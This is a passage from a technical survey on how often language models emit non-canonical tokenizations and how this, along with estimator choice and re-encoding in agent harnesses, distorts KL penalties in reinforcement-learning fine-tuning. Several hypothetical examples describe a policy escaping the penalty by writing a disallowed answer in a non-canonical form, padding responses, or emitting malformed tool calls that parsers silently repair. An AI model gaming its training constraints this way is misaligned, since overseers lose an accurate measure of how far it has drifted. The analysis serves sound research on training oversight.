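Because the log-losses are rounded to a tenth of a bit, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B could be between 0.35 and 0.41. The differences on a second collection, WikiText, are the same to within a tenth of a bit, as expected, since *Z* depends on the model, not the test data.

To estimate *Z*, Vieira and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from each model while blocking every token that would make the sequence non-canonical. At each step they recorded the total probability of the remaining tokens. They multiplied these probabilities within each sample, then averaged the products across samples. Their test for canonical sequences checks only neighbouring pairs of tokens and occasionally misjudges a pair. They corrected the wrongly blocked pairs they found in a corpus, but any that remain would make the estimate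 of *Z* too low.

These rates are for whole samples, and they depend heavily on sample length. Geh and colleagues also sampled without a prompt and saw the percentage of canonical sequences drop as the samples grew longer. The rate levelled off after about 256 tokens for the Llama models in the table, but for GPT-2 it was still falling at 1,024 tokens, where Vieira and colleagues cut the samples off. GPT-2's rates for untruncated samples are therefore lower than the table shows.

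Chatzi and colleagues prove for BPE and two other common kinds of tokenizer that adding a token to a non-canonical sequence can't make it canonical. A response with one non-canonical split therefore stays non-canonical however long it gets, so extra length can only raise the chance that a response is non-canonical. Most tokenizers first cut text at spaces and punctuation, and the proof still holds with this step except in a few special cases. For example, GPT-2's encoder merges two line breaks at the end of a text into one token but keeps them separate if a letter follows. Two separate line-break tokens are therefore non-canonical if the model stops there but canonical if it then writes "I".

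The kind of text also matters. Geh and colleagues found that a large majority of the non-canonical samples were not English prose. Many were code or text in languages that rely on Unicode characters. A model can therefore have a canonical share near 1 for most short English strings and still write most of its unprompted samples non-canonically.

### How often does it happen when the model has a prompt?

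Reinforcement learning nearly always starts from prompts, so prompted rates are closer to what a trainer would see. Chatzi and colleagues asked models to translate, spell-check or rephrase short Wikipedia texts of 30 to 300 characters. They used 100 texts per language and ran every prompt 100 times with different random seeds. For the two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they could compare the sampled tokens with the canonical ones directly. They also gave these two models school maths problems as a fourth task. The table gives the percentage of non-canonical outputs, with Llama first and Qwen second.

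| Output language | Translation | Spell checking | Rephrasing | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 5.5 / 8.6 | 0.2 / 0.7 | 4.2 / 0.7 |
| French | 3.5 / 8.6 | 11.8 / 18.4 | 2.2 / 3.7 | 13.0 / 0.6 |
| German | 6.1 / 17.6 | 10.4 / 19.0 | 5.7 / 4.9 | 22.3 / 29.4 |
| Swahili | 18.6 / 37.2 | 17.4 / 19.4 | 10.3 / 18.0 | 32.7 / 42.5 |
| Turkish | 27.6 / 44.4 | 26.8 / 33.4 | 17.0 / 17.0 | – |

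The rate of non-canonical output varies greatly by language. When rephrasing text, the same Qwen model produces non-canonical tokenizations less than 1% of the time in English but 17% of the time in Turkish. Rates are consistently higher for spell checking than for rephrasing, possibly because the inputs contained random typos and some of the outputs kept them. Misspelled words are rare strings, and rare strings have the lowest canonical share.

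Chatzi and colleagues tested only languages in Latin script. They reason that tokens in most other scripts very often hold at most one character, which leaves few ways to split a text differently. That may be true of many outputs, but measurements by Chirkova and colleagues suggest it is not a general rule. They sampled non-canonical forms for 1.8% of words in Urdu and 3.1% of text blocks in Chinese, compared with 0.2% in French.

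They also looked for the effect in five commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some of these services return only the text and the number of tokens, so the researchers looked for identical outputs with different token counts. In German, they found such pairs from every commercial model except Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but a few of that model's outputs (under 1%) also had a token count that didn't match the canonical one. For GPT-5 mini, at least 7% of the Turkish and Swahili prompts produced identical texts with different counts. Since customers pay by the token, one could pay up to 15% more than another for the same German text.

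Comparing token counts misses any split that moves a boundary without changing the number of tokens, so the commercial figures are lower limits. In Dong and Qin's audit, which used different models, about a quarter of the differences were of this kind.

Once a non-canonical split appears in the context, the model also tends to repeat it. Chatzi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate longer English texts into German and tracked words that it first wrote non-canonically. In 88% of cases it used the same non-canonical split for every later occurrence, up to ten. In 10% it returned to the canonical form for all of them, and in 2% it mixed the two. Cao and Rimell had noticed a related effect in their own model, which gave a repeated word a much lower probability if its tokenization changed between occurrences.

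### What an audit of training rollouts found

Dong and Qin mainly study how far re-encoding moves a training update, but they also counted how often it changes the tokens. They tested four models on three-digit addition and GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems in English, with and without the chat template that marks the user's and the model's turns. In each setting, they drew 8 rollouts for each of 256 prompts, or 2,048 in total, using the sampling parameters from their training experiments. They then decoded every rollout, encoded the text again and compared the new tokens with the originals.

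| Rollouts changed by re-encoding | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | 4 (0.20%) | 1 (0.05%) | 0 | 7 (0.34%) |
| GSM8K, no chat template | 83 (4.05%) | 8 (0.39%) | 1 (0.05%) | 5 (0.24%) |
| GSM8K, with chat template | 106 (5.18%) | 3 (0.15%) | 0 | 1 (0.05%) |

The counts exclude six rollouts where the difference did not come from tokenization, such as those that the length limit cut off in the middle of a character. Across all settings, 219 rollouts changed, by an average of 2.6 tokens each. In 201 of the 274 places where the sequences differed, the encoder merged tokens that the model had written separately. This fits what Pohl and colleagues observed, that much of the non-canonical probability lies one split away from the canonical form.

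Dong and Qin found far fewer non-canonical outputs from Llama than Chatzi and colleagues did (0.05% or 0.24%, compared with 4.2%), although both studies used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on English school maths. The sampling method probably explains much of the difference. Chatzi and colleagues sampled from the model's full next-token distribution, while Dong and Qin used top-*p* sampling at 0.95, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. A token that begins a non-canonical split usually has a low probability, so top-*p* sampling is likely to discard it. The prompts also differed, and Dong and Qin capped GSM8K responses at 200 tokens. Neither study varied one of these settings alone, so the size of each effect is unknown.

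A trainer who uses top-*p* sampling will therefore see few non-canonical rollouts, but the model's full distribution, which the KL formulas use, may give non-canonical tokenizations considerably more probability than those rollouts suggest.

### From a per-token rate to a per-response rate

The largest rates in the audit, 0.08% of tokens and 5.2% of responses, are consistent despite the gap between them. If a response has 170 tokens, a plausible length under the 200-token cap, and 0.08% of tokens differ from their re-encoding, then it contains 170 × 0.0008 = 0.136 differing tokens on average.

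If each token had the same independent chance of differing, the fraction of responses with at least one would be

$$1-(1-0.0008)^{170}\approx 0.127,$$

or about 13%. That is more than twice what Dong and Qin observed. The error lies in the assumption of independence. When a model writes "T" + "he" instead of "The", both tokens differ from the encoder's choice, so differing tokens come at least in pairs whenever the encoder merges them. With 2.6 differing tokens per affected response, the calculation becomes

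$$\frac{170\times 0.0008}{2.6}\approx 0.052,$$

which matches the observed 5.2%.

Modern reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, and for them the per-response rate could be much higher. If each group of 2.6 tokens counts as one event, events occur at a rate of 0.0008/2.6, or about 0.0003 per token. If events are independent, a 2,000-token response contains at least one with probability 1 − exp(−0.62), about 46%, and a 10,000-token response with probability about 95%. The repetition that Chatzi and colleagues found would lower both numbers, because it concentrates the differing tokens in fewer responses. Both numbers are also for the worst model in the audit. Qwen3-8B had one affected rollout among 2,048 on GSM8K without the chat template, and at that rate only about 3% of 10,000-token responses would be affected, but a single rollout is weak evidence for any rate.

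### Do larger models do this less?

The audit suggests that they do. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, has by far the highest rates on GSM8K, but it is also from an older generation than the Qwen3 models, so size is not the only difference. The two Qwen3 models make a fairer comparison. Over all three settings, re-encoding changed 12 of 6,144 rollouts from the 1.7B model and one from the 8B model.

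The unprompted rates track model size less consistently. Among the GPT-2 models, the large one has the highest canonicality rate, but the medium one's rate is no higher than the small one's. Llama 3.2 3B has a higher rate than Llama 3.2 1B, but Llama 3.1 8B, from an earlier release, is only slightly above the 1B model.

Comparisons within model families suggest that larger models write canonically more often, but they cover few models, and Llama 3.1 8B still writes most of its unprompted samples non-canonically. Comparing Qwen2.5 models across studies adds little evidence. On English school maths, Chatzi and colleagues report a non-canonical rate of 0.7% for the 7B model, and Dong and Qin report 4% to 5% for the 0.5B model, even though top-*p* sampling should have lowered the smaller model's rate. But the two studies' rates for Llama 3.1 8B differ by a factor of at least 17, so the smaller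 gap between their Qwen2.5 rates may not be due to size.

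## How is the penalty estimated in practice, and on which tokens?

To estimate the KL divergence, trainers sample responses from the policy, compute the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the tokens, and average a simple function of these log-probabilities. If they score the same tokens the policy sampled and sum the terms over the whole response, the average converges to the token-sequence KL, which is an upper bound on the string KL. Many trainers don't follow this procedure exactly.

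### Three estimators

Sampling is necessary because there are too many possible responses to sum over. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>5,107</sup> sequences of 1,000 tokens. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three formulas for estimating the KL from samples, all of which are still in use. Write ρ for the ratio π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)/π(*y*) of the sampled output's probabilities under the reference and the policy. Then

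$$k_1=-\log\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\log\rho.$$

The first, k1, is the log-ratio from the definition of the KL. It is unbiased, so its average over many samples approaches the true KL. It is negative on any single sample that is more probable under the reference than under the policy.

The extra term in k3, ρ − 1, averages to zero over the policy's samples, because weighting π<sub>ref</sub>/π by π and summing gives 1. So k3 is also unbiased. It is never negative, because log ρ is never more than ρ − 1. k2 is never negative either, but it is biased.

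In the earlier example, the reference answers "Yes" and "No" equally often and the policy answers "Yes" 90% of the time, so the true KL is 0.368.

| Estimator | On a "Yes" | On a "No" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

Schulman tested the formulas k1, k2 and k3 on two bell curves. When the curves nearly coincided, with a KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. At a KL of 0.5, k2 was 25% too high on average, while k3 was unbiased and varied a little less than k1.

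k3 doesn't have this advantage for every pair of distributions. In the "Yes" and "No" example its standard deviation is 0.67, slightly more than the 0.66 of k1. Amini and colleagues found a far larger difference when they fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and measured its divergence from the original. k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Negative reviews were common under the original model and very rare under the new one, so ρ was enormous when one did come up. They attributed k3's wrong average to numerical instability. They applied k3 to whole responses, whereas most trainers apply it to each token, where the ratios are less extreme.

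### Using the whole next-token distribution

Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that still samples a response, but replaces each sampled token's log-ratio with the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at that position. The exact KL is a sum over the vocabulary, and the models already compute the probabilities it needs. They call the estimator Rao-Blackwellized, after a statistical result that averaging out part of the randomness in an estimate never increases its variance. The estimator is unbiased, and it is never negative because it adds up exact KL divergences.

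In the earlier example of the word "the", k1 is either −0.68 or 3.91 on a single sample. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate is 1.61 every time, because the sum includes both possible first tokens whichever one the policy sampled.

On the film reviews, this estimator reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, so it needs about half as many samples as k1 for the same precision. Amini and colleagues then did five training runs with each estimator. Rewards and divergences varied widely between the k1 runs and less between the Rao-Blackwellized runs. They also trained 18 models with each estimator at different values of β and selected those that no other model beat on both reward and KL. The Rao-Blackwellized runs produced 76% of the selected models, and 95% of the selected models with a KL below 5 nats.

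### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

A trainer can use the estimate in either of two places. The first is the reward, where the trainer treats the estimate as a fixed number for the sampled response and subtracts β times that number. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard method for training on human preferences, works this way and, as Brown and colleagues describe, applies the penalty at every token.

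In the second approach, the trainer adds the formula itself to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and the software differentiates it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, popularized this approach using k3 as the formula.

The update differs depending on whether the KL estimate is differentiated directly or subtracted from the reward. The KL depends on the policy through the log-ratios and through how often the policy produces each response. Automatic differentiation of the estimate accounts only for the log-ratios, while subtracting it from the reward accounts only for the frequencies. Tang and Munos show that a correct gradient generally needs both.

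In the "Yes" and "No" example, the update can only change the probability of "Yes". The table shows the average slope of the penalty when that probability is 90%. The correct slope is 2.20, and a positive slope pulls the policy back towards the reference.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 2.20 | 0 |
| k2 | −1.12 | 2.20 |
| k3 | −2.25 | 4.44 |

In the reward, k1 is correct. It subtracts 0.588 for a "Yes" and adds 1.609 for a "No", a difference of 2.20. The negative values of k1 are useful because they reward answers that the policy has come to give too rarely. With k3, the reward loses 2.391 for a "No" and only 0.143 for a "Yes", which makes the policy say "No" even less when it already says it too rarely.

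When used in the loss, k1 has a gradient that averages to zero, so it only adds noise. k2 gives the correct gradient, although its value is a biased estimate of the KL. k3 gives the gradient of the opposite KL, from reference to policy. Using k3 still pulls the policy towards the reference, but Tang and Munos show that it leads to a different trade-off with the reward.

These errors affect how strongly the penalty constrains the policy, but not the accuracy of the measurement. With k1 in the loss, the penalty doesn't constrain the policy on average, however high β is set, but the logged value of k1 is still an unbiased estimate of how far the policy has moved.

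### What biased gradients do to training

The choice between k3 in the loss and the correct gradient may matter little when the policy stays close to the reference, because the two directions of the KL are then nearly equal. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on maths problems with β at 0.001, and both methods gave about the same reward for a given KL. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, a task where the divergence starts out large. The correct gradient reduced the KL steadily, while k3 in the loss made little progress.

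Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β they tried, from 0.05 to 1. With k1 in the loss, some runs of each model became unstable. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and, despite the bias, with k3 in the loss.

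Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6.21% higher in relative terms on maths tests and 19.06% higher on college science questions, which were not part of its training. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% on maths and 3.65% on science. Both models scored higher on both subjects, but their gains differed so much that the size of the benefit elsewhere is hard to predict.

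Shah and colleagues left out k2, which other work supports using in the loss. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applies the penalty to whole responses from diffusion language models, which do not write strictly from left to right. In that setting, k3 is unstable because it contains an exponential. k2 gave stable training in a comparison on Sudoku puzzles. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2, so that both the value and the gradient are unbiased.

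These results assume that the responses come from the current policy. To save time, trainers often update on responses from a slightly older copy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) does this and multiplies each k3 term by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older copy. The gradient of this product also accounts for how the sampling frequencies change, which removes the bias. According to DeepSeek, the original k3 goes wrong especially when a sampled token is much less probable under the current policy than under the reference. ρ is then very large, and so is the update.

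Even a correct gradient of each token's KL omits part of the gradient of the whole response's KL. Tang and Munos point out that an early token changes the contexts in which the policy chooses later ones. Suppose that starting a word with "t" instead of "the" leads to contexts where the policy diverges sharply from the reference. A token-level loss penalizes the later divergence but does not discourage the choice of "t". In their imitation experiment, gradients that included the effect of early tokens on later contexts reduced the KL faster.

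### Averaging over response length

The bound on the string KL applies to the sum over a response's tokens. Lambert's sample code computes this sum, but many trainers report an average per token. The documentation for PyTorch's k3 function, *k3_kl_token_estimate*, leaves the choice between sum and average to the user.

The limit on a whole response is the per-token average multiplied by the response's length. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 8 nats for 24 tokens would be only 0.002 nats per token if spread over 4,000 tokens. A reasoning model with a reported average of 0.005 nats per token and responses of 4,000 tokens has a total of 20 nats, which leaves room for a large change in the text.

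Multiplying the average KL per token by the average response length gives the average KL per response only if the trainer pools all the tokens before averaging. Suppose half the responses have 10 tokens and no divergence, and half have 10,000 tokens and diverge by 0.01 nats per token, or 100 nats each. The true average is 50 nats per response. A trainer that averages within each response and then across responses reports 0.005 nats per token. Multiplying that by the average length of 5,005 tokens gives about 25 nats, half the true value.

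Averaging the penalty over tokens can also weaken it. The original GRPO divides both the penalty and the reward term by the length of each response, so their balance within a response stays the same. If a trainer instead subtracts the per-token average KL from an undivided reward, a β of 0.05 on a 2,000-token response has the same effect as a β of 0.000025 on the summed KL. The policy can then lower its penalty by padding its answer with text to which it and the reference model assign similar probabilities.

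### Scoring the policy's own tokens

In Lambert's code, the trainer passes the generated token IDs straight to both models and never converts them to text. If the policy wrote "t" + "he", the code compares the models on "t" + "he", so non-canonical output counts in full toward the penalty.

According to PyTorch's documentation, k3 is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy. On other tokens, k3 is still never negative, but it doesn't estimate the KL in either direction. Some agent software decodes responses into text and encodes them again. When the new tokens differ from the sampled ones, a trainer that uses k3 computes it on tokens the policy didn't sample.

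In the example with strings A and B, the policy had learned to write the unacceptable answer B in a non-canonical form, and the re-encoded KL score with k1 was −0.35. To apply k3, treat each tokenization as a single outcome. Half the responses decode to A, whose canonical form has a ρ of 0.98/0.49 = 2, so k3 is 2 − 1 − 0.693 = 0.307. The other half decode to B, whose canonical form is equally probable under both models, so k3 is 0. The score is

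$$0.5\times 0.307+0.5\times 0=0.153.$$

On the sampled tokens, k3 averages 2.70, which is the true token-sequence KL. The term ρ − 1 should average zero, but on the re-encoded tokens it averages 0.5 and raises the score from −0.35 to 0.15. The negative score would give a trainer reason to suspect a mistake, but 0.15 looks like the score of a policy that has barely moved.

### Training on fixed responses

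Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not sample from the policy during training. It uses a fixed collection of response pairs in which people, or another model, have marked the better one. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, DPO starts from the known form of the best policy under a KL penalty and uses it to eliminate the reward. Solving that form for the reward gives β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a constant that is the same for both responses to a prompt. The constant cancels when the two are compared, which leaves the loss

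$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

where *y*<sub>*w*</sub> is the better response, *y*<sub>*l*</sub> is the worse one, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>).

Preference datasets usually store text, so the trainer encodes both responses and gets canonical tokens. The loss then depends only on the probabilities of those tokens, each in the context of the ones before it. Apart from a few special cases, every prefix of a canonical sequence is canonical, so these contexts are canonical too. What the policy would write after a non-canonical split could therefore change completely without changing the loss.

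A variant of the example with A and B shows how much text this can involve. The reference is the same, and the collection contains one pair, in which A is better than B.

| Token sequence | Reference | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| A, canonical | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| A, non-canonical | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B, canonical | 0.009 | 0.0045 |
| B, non-canonical | 0.001 | 0.4955 |

Both canonical forms are half as probable as before. Their log-ratios are equal and cancel, so the loss is log 2, the same as for an unchanged copy of the reference. But the policy now writes B half the time, up from 1%. Nothing in the loss pushes the policy towards this state, so the example shows a missing constraint, not a likely result of DPO. The loss also leaves out canonical responses outside the collection, which are far more numerous.

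The remedy is to sample from the trained model and measure its KL on those samples. Amini and colleagues got the figure of 6.76 nats this way, using their DPO-trained film-review model.

Some penalties use responses from the reference model. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replays correct answers that the reference wrote, to preserve old skills while the policy learns new ones. If a trainer samples all its responses from the reference and keeps the token IDs, it can estimate the KL from reference to policy, which also bounds the corresponding string KL. But this direction penalizes new behaviour less. In the earlier example, where the policy gives 10% probability to an answer that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference, the KL from reference to policy is only 0.11 nats, compared with 1.06 in the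 usual direction.

### How many RLVR recipes still use a penalty?

Most of the recent recipes that Lambert discusses have no KL penalty. These include GLM-5, TMax and the whole Kimi series from K2 to K3, which doesn't even keep a reference model. The GLM-5 developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement. DeepSeek-V3.2 is an exception and keeps a penalty with a corrected k3 term. The training library open-instruct includes the penalty in the loss with a fixed coefficient β of 0.05, but Lambert also shows a healthy open-instruct run with β set to zero.

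Experiments help explain why developers drop the KL penalty. *AGPO* (2026) compares penalty weights (β) of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. First-attempt accuracy was highest without a penalty on all five maths benchmarks, though by small margins. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, accuracy was 30.1%, 29.2% and 28.5% respectively. However, performance without the penalty declined noticeably when training ran for hundreds of steps.

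A larger β can lower the success rate much more. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tests β from 0.001 to 0.3 on Qwen2.5-0.5B and compares the penalty with replaying correct solutions found during training. On the MathIR task, a β of 0.3 produced more varied solutions than replay, but the policy solved only 20.7% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 81.6% for replay. On PantryPlan, the same β produced more variety than replay and a slightly higher success rate, 82.5% compared with 79.7%.

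Developers who drop the reference model often still limit how far the policy moves from the copy that generated the rollouts. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a KL penalty for this in its GRPO baseline for small models trained from scratch. When the reward came only at the end of a sequence, removing the penalty made errors increase over training. Lambert describes methods for GLM and Kimi that instead skip the update for tokens whose probability differs too much between the policy and that copy. These methods restrict each update, but many small updates can still move the policy far from its starting point.

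## What happens when a trainer scores tokens the model did not sample?

When a trainer re-encodes text before scoring it, it computes log-probabilities, and any KL term built from them, for a token sequence the policy may never have sampled. Dong and Qin found that changing about one token in 25 this way shifts a training update about half as much as replacing the whole batch. But ordinary re-encoding changes far fewer tokens, and none of their training objectives includes a KL penalty, so their results are only indirect evidence about the penalty.

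### From sampled tokens to other tokens

A trainer that runs the model itself receives the sampled token IDs directly. It may not receive them when the model runs as an agent, which works on a task over several turns and calls tools such as a terminal. Developers usually run an agent inside existing software called a harness, which exchanges text messages with a server that runs the model. At each turn, the server encodes the conversation, the model samples tokens, and the server decodes them and sends back text. Unless the server also returns the token IDs, the trainer has only the text and must encode it again.

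In October 2025, vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, written with the team behind the training framework Agent Lightning, gave this problem its name. In the post's example, the model writes "HAVING" as "H" + "AVING", and the encoder later splits the same word into "HAV" + "ING". The trainer needs

$$\log\pi(\text{H}\mid x)+\log\pi(\text{AVING}\mid x,\text{H}),$$

where *x* is everything before the word, but it computes

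$$\log\pi(\text{HAV}\mid x)+\log\pi(\text{ING}\mid x,\text{HAV}).$$

If the response earned a high reward, the update raises the probability of "HAV" + "ING", which the policy did not sample. The error also changes the log-probabilities of later tokens, even if those tokens are all the same as before, because the trainer conditions them on different preceding tokens.

Drift can also happen in the middle of a rollout. Most harnesses send the whole conversation back as text at every turn, so the server encodes the model's earlier responses again. The model may then read "HAV" + "ING" where it wrote "H" + "AVING".

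### When the text changes too

The vLLM post lists two other causes of drift, tool calls and chat templates, which usually change the text itself. When a model writes a tool call, the server parses it into a data structure, and a later step turns the structure back into text. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind*, a 2026 post about the training system Miles, gives an example in which the model writes a call without spaces after its colons and commas, and the re-rendered call has them. Some parsers also repair invalid calls. The vLLM post points out that this removes the model's mistakes from the text used in training, so training doesn't correct them.

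A chat template is a program that joins the messages of a conversation into one string, with markers between the turns. The default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete the model's earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives. Some harnesses deliver terminal output as user messages, so these templates delete reasoning repeatedly during a single task.

Dong and Qin constructed test cases for both causes. Re-applying a chat template changed the text in 4 of 6 tests, and re-rendering a tool call changed it in all 9. None of these tests produced different tokens for identical text. They also looked for places where the tokens change but the text doesn't at the boundaries between a model's writing and a tool's output, using maths solutions that contain calculator results. Encoding the two parts together instead of separately changed the tokens at 19 of 8,564 boundaries, each time because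 the encoder merged an equals sign with the "." or "-" that began the result.

For a KL penalty, changing the text is a more serious error than changing only the tokenization, because the trainer then scores a string the policy did not write. For example, a policy might learn to write malformed tool calls that the parser silently repairs. The trainer then compares the two models on the repaired calls, where they may agree, so the penalty can miss a real change in what the policy writes. If only the tokenization changes, the trainer still scores the policy's own string, and the re-encoded KL score is off by a term that depends on how strongly each model favors the canonical tokenization.

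### Keeping the token IDs

The remedy is to save the token IDs the model sampled and have the trainer score those same IDs. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, can return the token IDs of both prompt and response alongside the text in version 0.10.2 and later. Hugging Face states the rule as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The training code appends every sampled token to a running list. It still decodes each response to check for a tool call, but it never puts the decoded text back into the prompt.

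Only the tool's reply then needs encoding. To get its tokens with the right markers around them, the code renders a dummy conversation with and without a reply and keeps the difference. This works if adding a reply leaves everything before it unchanged. Hugging Face checked the templates of 19 model families and found that 18 have this property, while Qwen3's needs a one-line fix.

LMSYS calls the goal token-in, token-out, meaning that the tokens of each turn's prompt and response must form an exact prefix of the next turn's prompt. Miles meets this condition by placing a server between the harness and the model to hold the token list. Exact prefixes also save computation, because a trainer can process the 30 to 50 turns of a typical software task as one sequence instead of repeating the shared history for each turn. *GLM-5* (2026) similarly describes a gateway that records the token IDs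 of every request, and *ProRL Agent* (2026) sends token IDs to the model directly.

A trainer that keeps the sampled token IDs of every response can still score a response after the wrong prompt. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a case in which a server re-encodes an earlier response before the model writes its next one. Some frameworks put the originally sampled tokens back when they assemble the training data, so the trainer scores the next response after a prompt the model never saw. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* avoids this by inserting the stored IDs into the prompt before the model generates. *Agent Lightning v1.0* instead joins two turns only if their recorded tokens match exactly, and otherwise starts a new training sample. In its coding runs, only 36% of rollouts remained a single sample, although some of the splits came from summaries and sub-agents.

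Scoring each response after the prompt the model actually read also gives the right KL for a whole agent rollout. Let *p*<sub>*i*</sub> be the prompt tokens of call *i* and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> the tokens the policy sampled in reply. Given what the model has written, the harness and the tools behave the same way whether the policy or the reference wrote it. Their probabilities therefore cancel in the ratio, leaving

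$$\log\frac{P_{\pi}(\text{rollout})}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{rollout})}=\sum_i\log\frac{\pi(a_i\mid p_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i\mid p_i)}.$$

The average of this over the policy's rollouts is a true KL, and it bounds the KL over the rollouts' text. This holds even if the server re-encoded text between calls, as long as *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the resulting prompt.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, tested token preservation while training a terminal agent with 122 billion parameters. In 1,402 training samples, every token that the trainer scored was one the model had sampled. That result does not cover the tokens' contexts. When a later prompt contained a re-encoded copy of a response, the trainer replaced the copy with the sampled original, which He and colleagues warn about. The average gap between the log-probabilities from sampling and from training fell from 0.021 to 0.013. Some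 of that drop may come from a second change, in which the trainer reused the sampler's choice of which parts of the network process each token. This change addresses a different problem, which is that sampling and training software can give the same tokens different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows that this mismatch alone can make training collapse. Yang and colleagues turned off their KL penalty because the reference model did not reuse the sampler's choices, so the divergence was positive before training had changed anything.

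Preserving IDs has other limits. Some agents replace their history with a summary when it gets too long. Hugging Face's workaround treats everything up to the last such edit as a prompt and trains only on what follows, which may be a few hundred tokens out of tens of thousands. A KL penalty computed on those tokens does not cover the rest. The server must also decide whether a message from the harness matches one it has stored. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) warns that its loosest setting compares only roles and visible text, so the trainer may keep a tool call the agent never made. Finally, the tokens a policy was trained on may not match the template used after release. According to *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a missing newline or a trailing space can noticeably degrade a deployed model.

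### How far does a changed tokenization move an update?

These developers give good reasons to keep token IDs but don't measure how much harm the wrong tokens do by themselves. Dong and Qin measure this by computing two updates from the same checkpoint and the same 8 rollouts. One update uses the tokens the model sampled. The other splits some of those tokens into two shorter ones that spell the same text, such as "The" into "T" + "he". The text, the rewards and the advantages (how much better each rollout scored than others for the same prompt) are identical, so any difference between the updates comes from tokenization.

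An update is a long list of parameter changes, Δ*W*. They measure the difference between two updates as the distance between them divided by their average length:

$$c=\frac{\lVert\Delta W_1-\Delta W_2\rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert\Delta W_1\rVert+\lVert\Delta W_2\rVert\right)}.$$

For updates of equal length, *c* is 0 if they are identical, about 1.41 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Dong and Qin also compute an update on 8 different rollouts from the same task, to judge whether a value of *c* is large. The ratio *R* is the average *c* between the original and split versions of a batch, divided by the average *c* between two different batches. An *R* of 1 means changing the tokenization changes the update as much as changing the rollouts does.

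That is a demanding yardstick, because updates from such small batches differ a lot. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on three-digit addition, the average *c* between batches was 1.16. When Dong and Qin split one randomly chosen token in each rollout, about one token in 25, *R* was 0.556. It rose with the share of tokens they split:

| Model | *R*, 3% of tokens split | *R*, 10% split | *R*, about a third split |
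|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The Qwen models, which share a vocabulary, show no clear trend with size. Llama's values are lower throughout, but it differs from the other models in too many ways to assume that its vocabulary is the reason.

*R* also depends on which token changes. With one split per rollout, *R* was 0.715 for the earliest token that could be split and 0.433 for the latest. An early split makes the trainer condition more tokens on a changed history, but that alone doesn't explain the difference. *R* still differed when Dong and Qin compared early, random and late splits that affected the same fraction of later tokens. Early and late tokens are also different words with different probabilities, so position may be only part of the reason.

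Most of these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Training every parameter lowered *R* from 0.764 to 0.511, averaged over six split fractions. The effect doesn't depend on the optimizer either, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Using the raw gradient reduced *R* from 0.475 to 0.344 at the lowest fraction, but raised it slightly, from 0.945 to 0.972, at the highest. Dong and Qin also tried five training objectives that weight tokens differently, and the two versions of a batch gave substantially different updates under all five.

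Even a large difference between the original and split updates could be harmless if it pointed in a random direction for each batch, because the differences would mostly cancel over many updates. Dong and Qin therefore measured how well the differences align across batches, using a statistic ρ that is 0 if the differences share no direction and 1 if they are identical. The value of ρ was 0.026 when they split 3% of tokens, 0.145 when they split a third, and 0.160 when they split only the earliest possible token in each rollout. For differences between ordinary batches, it was 0.011.

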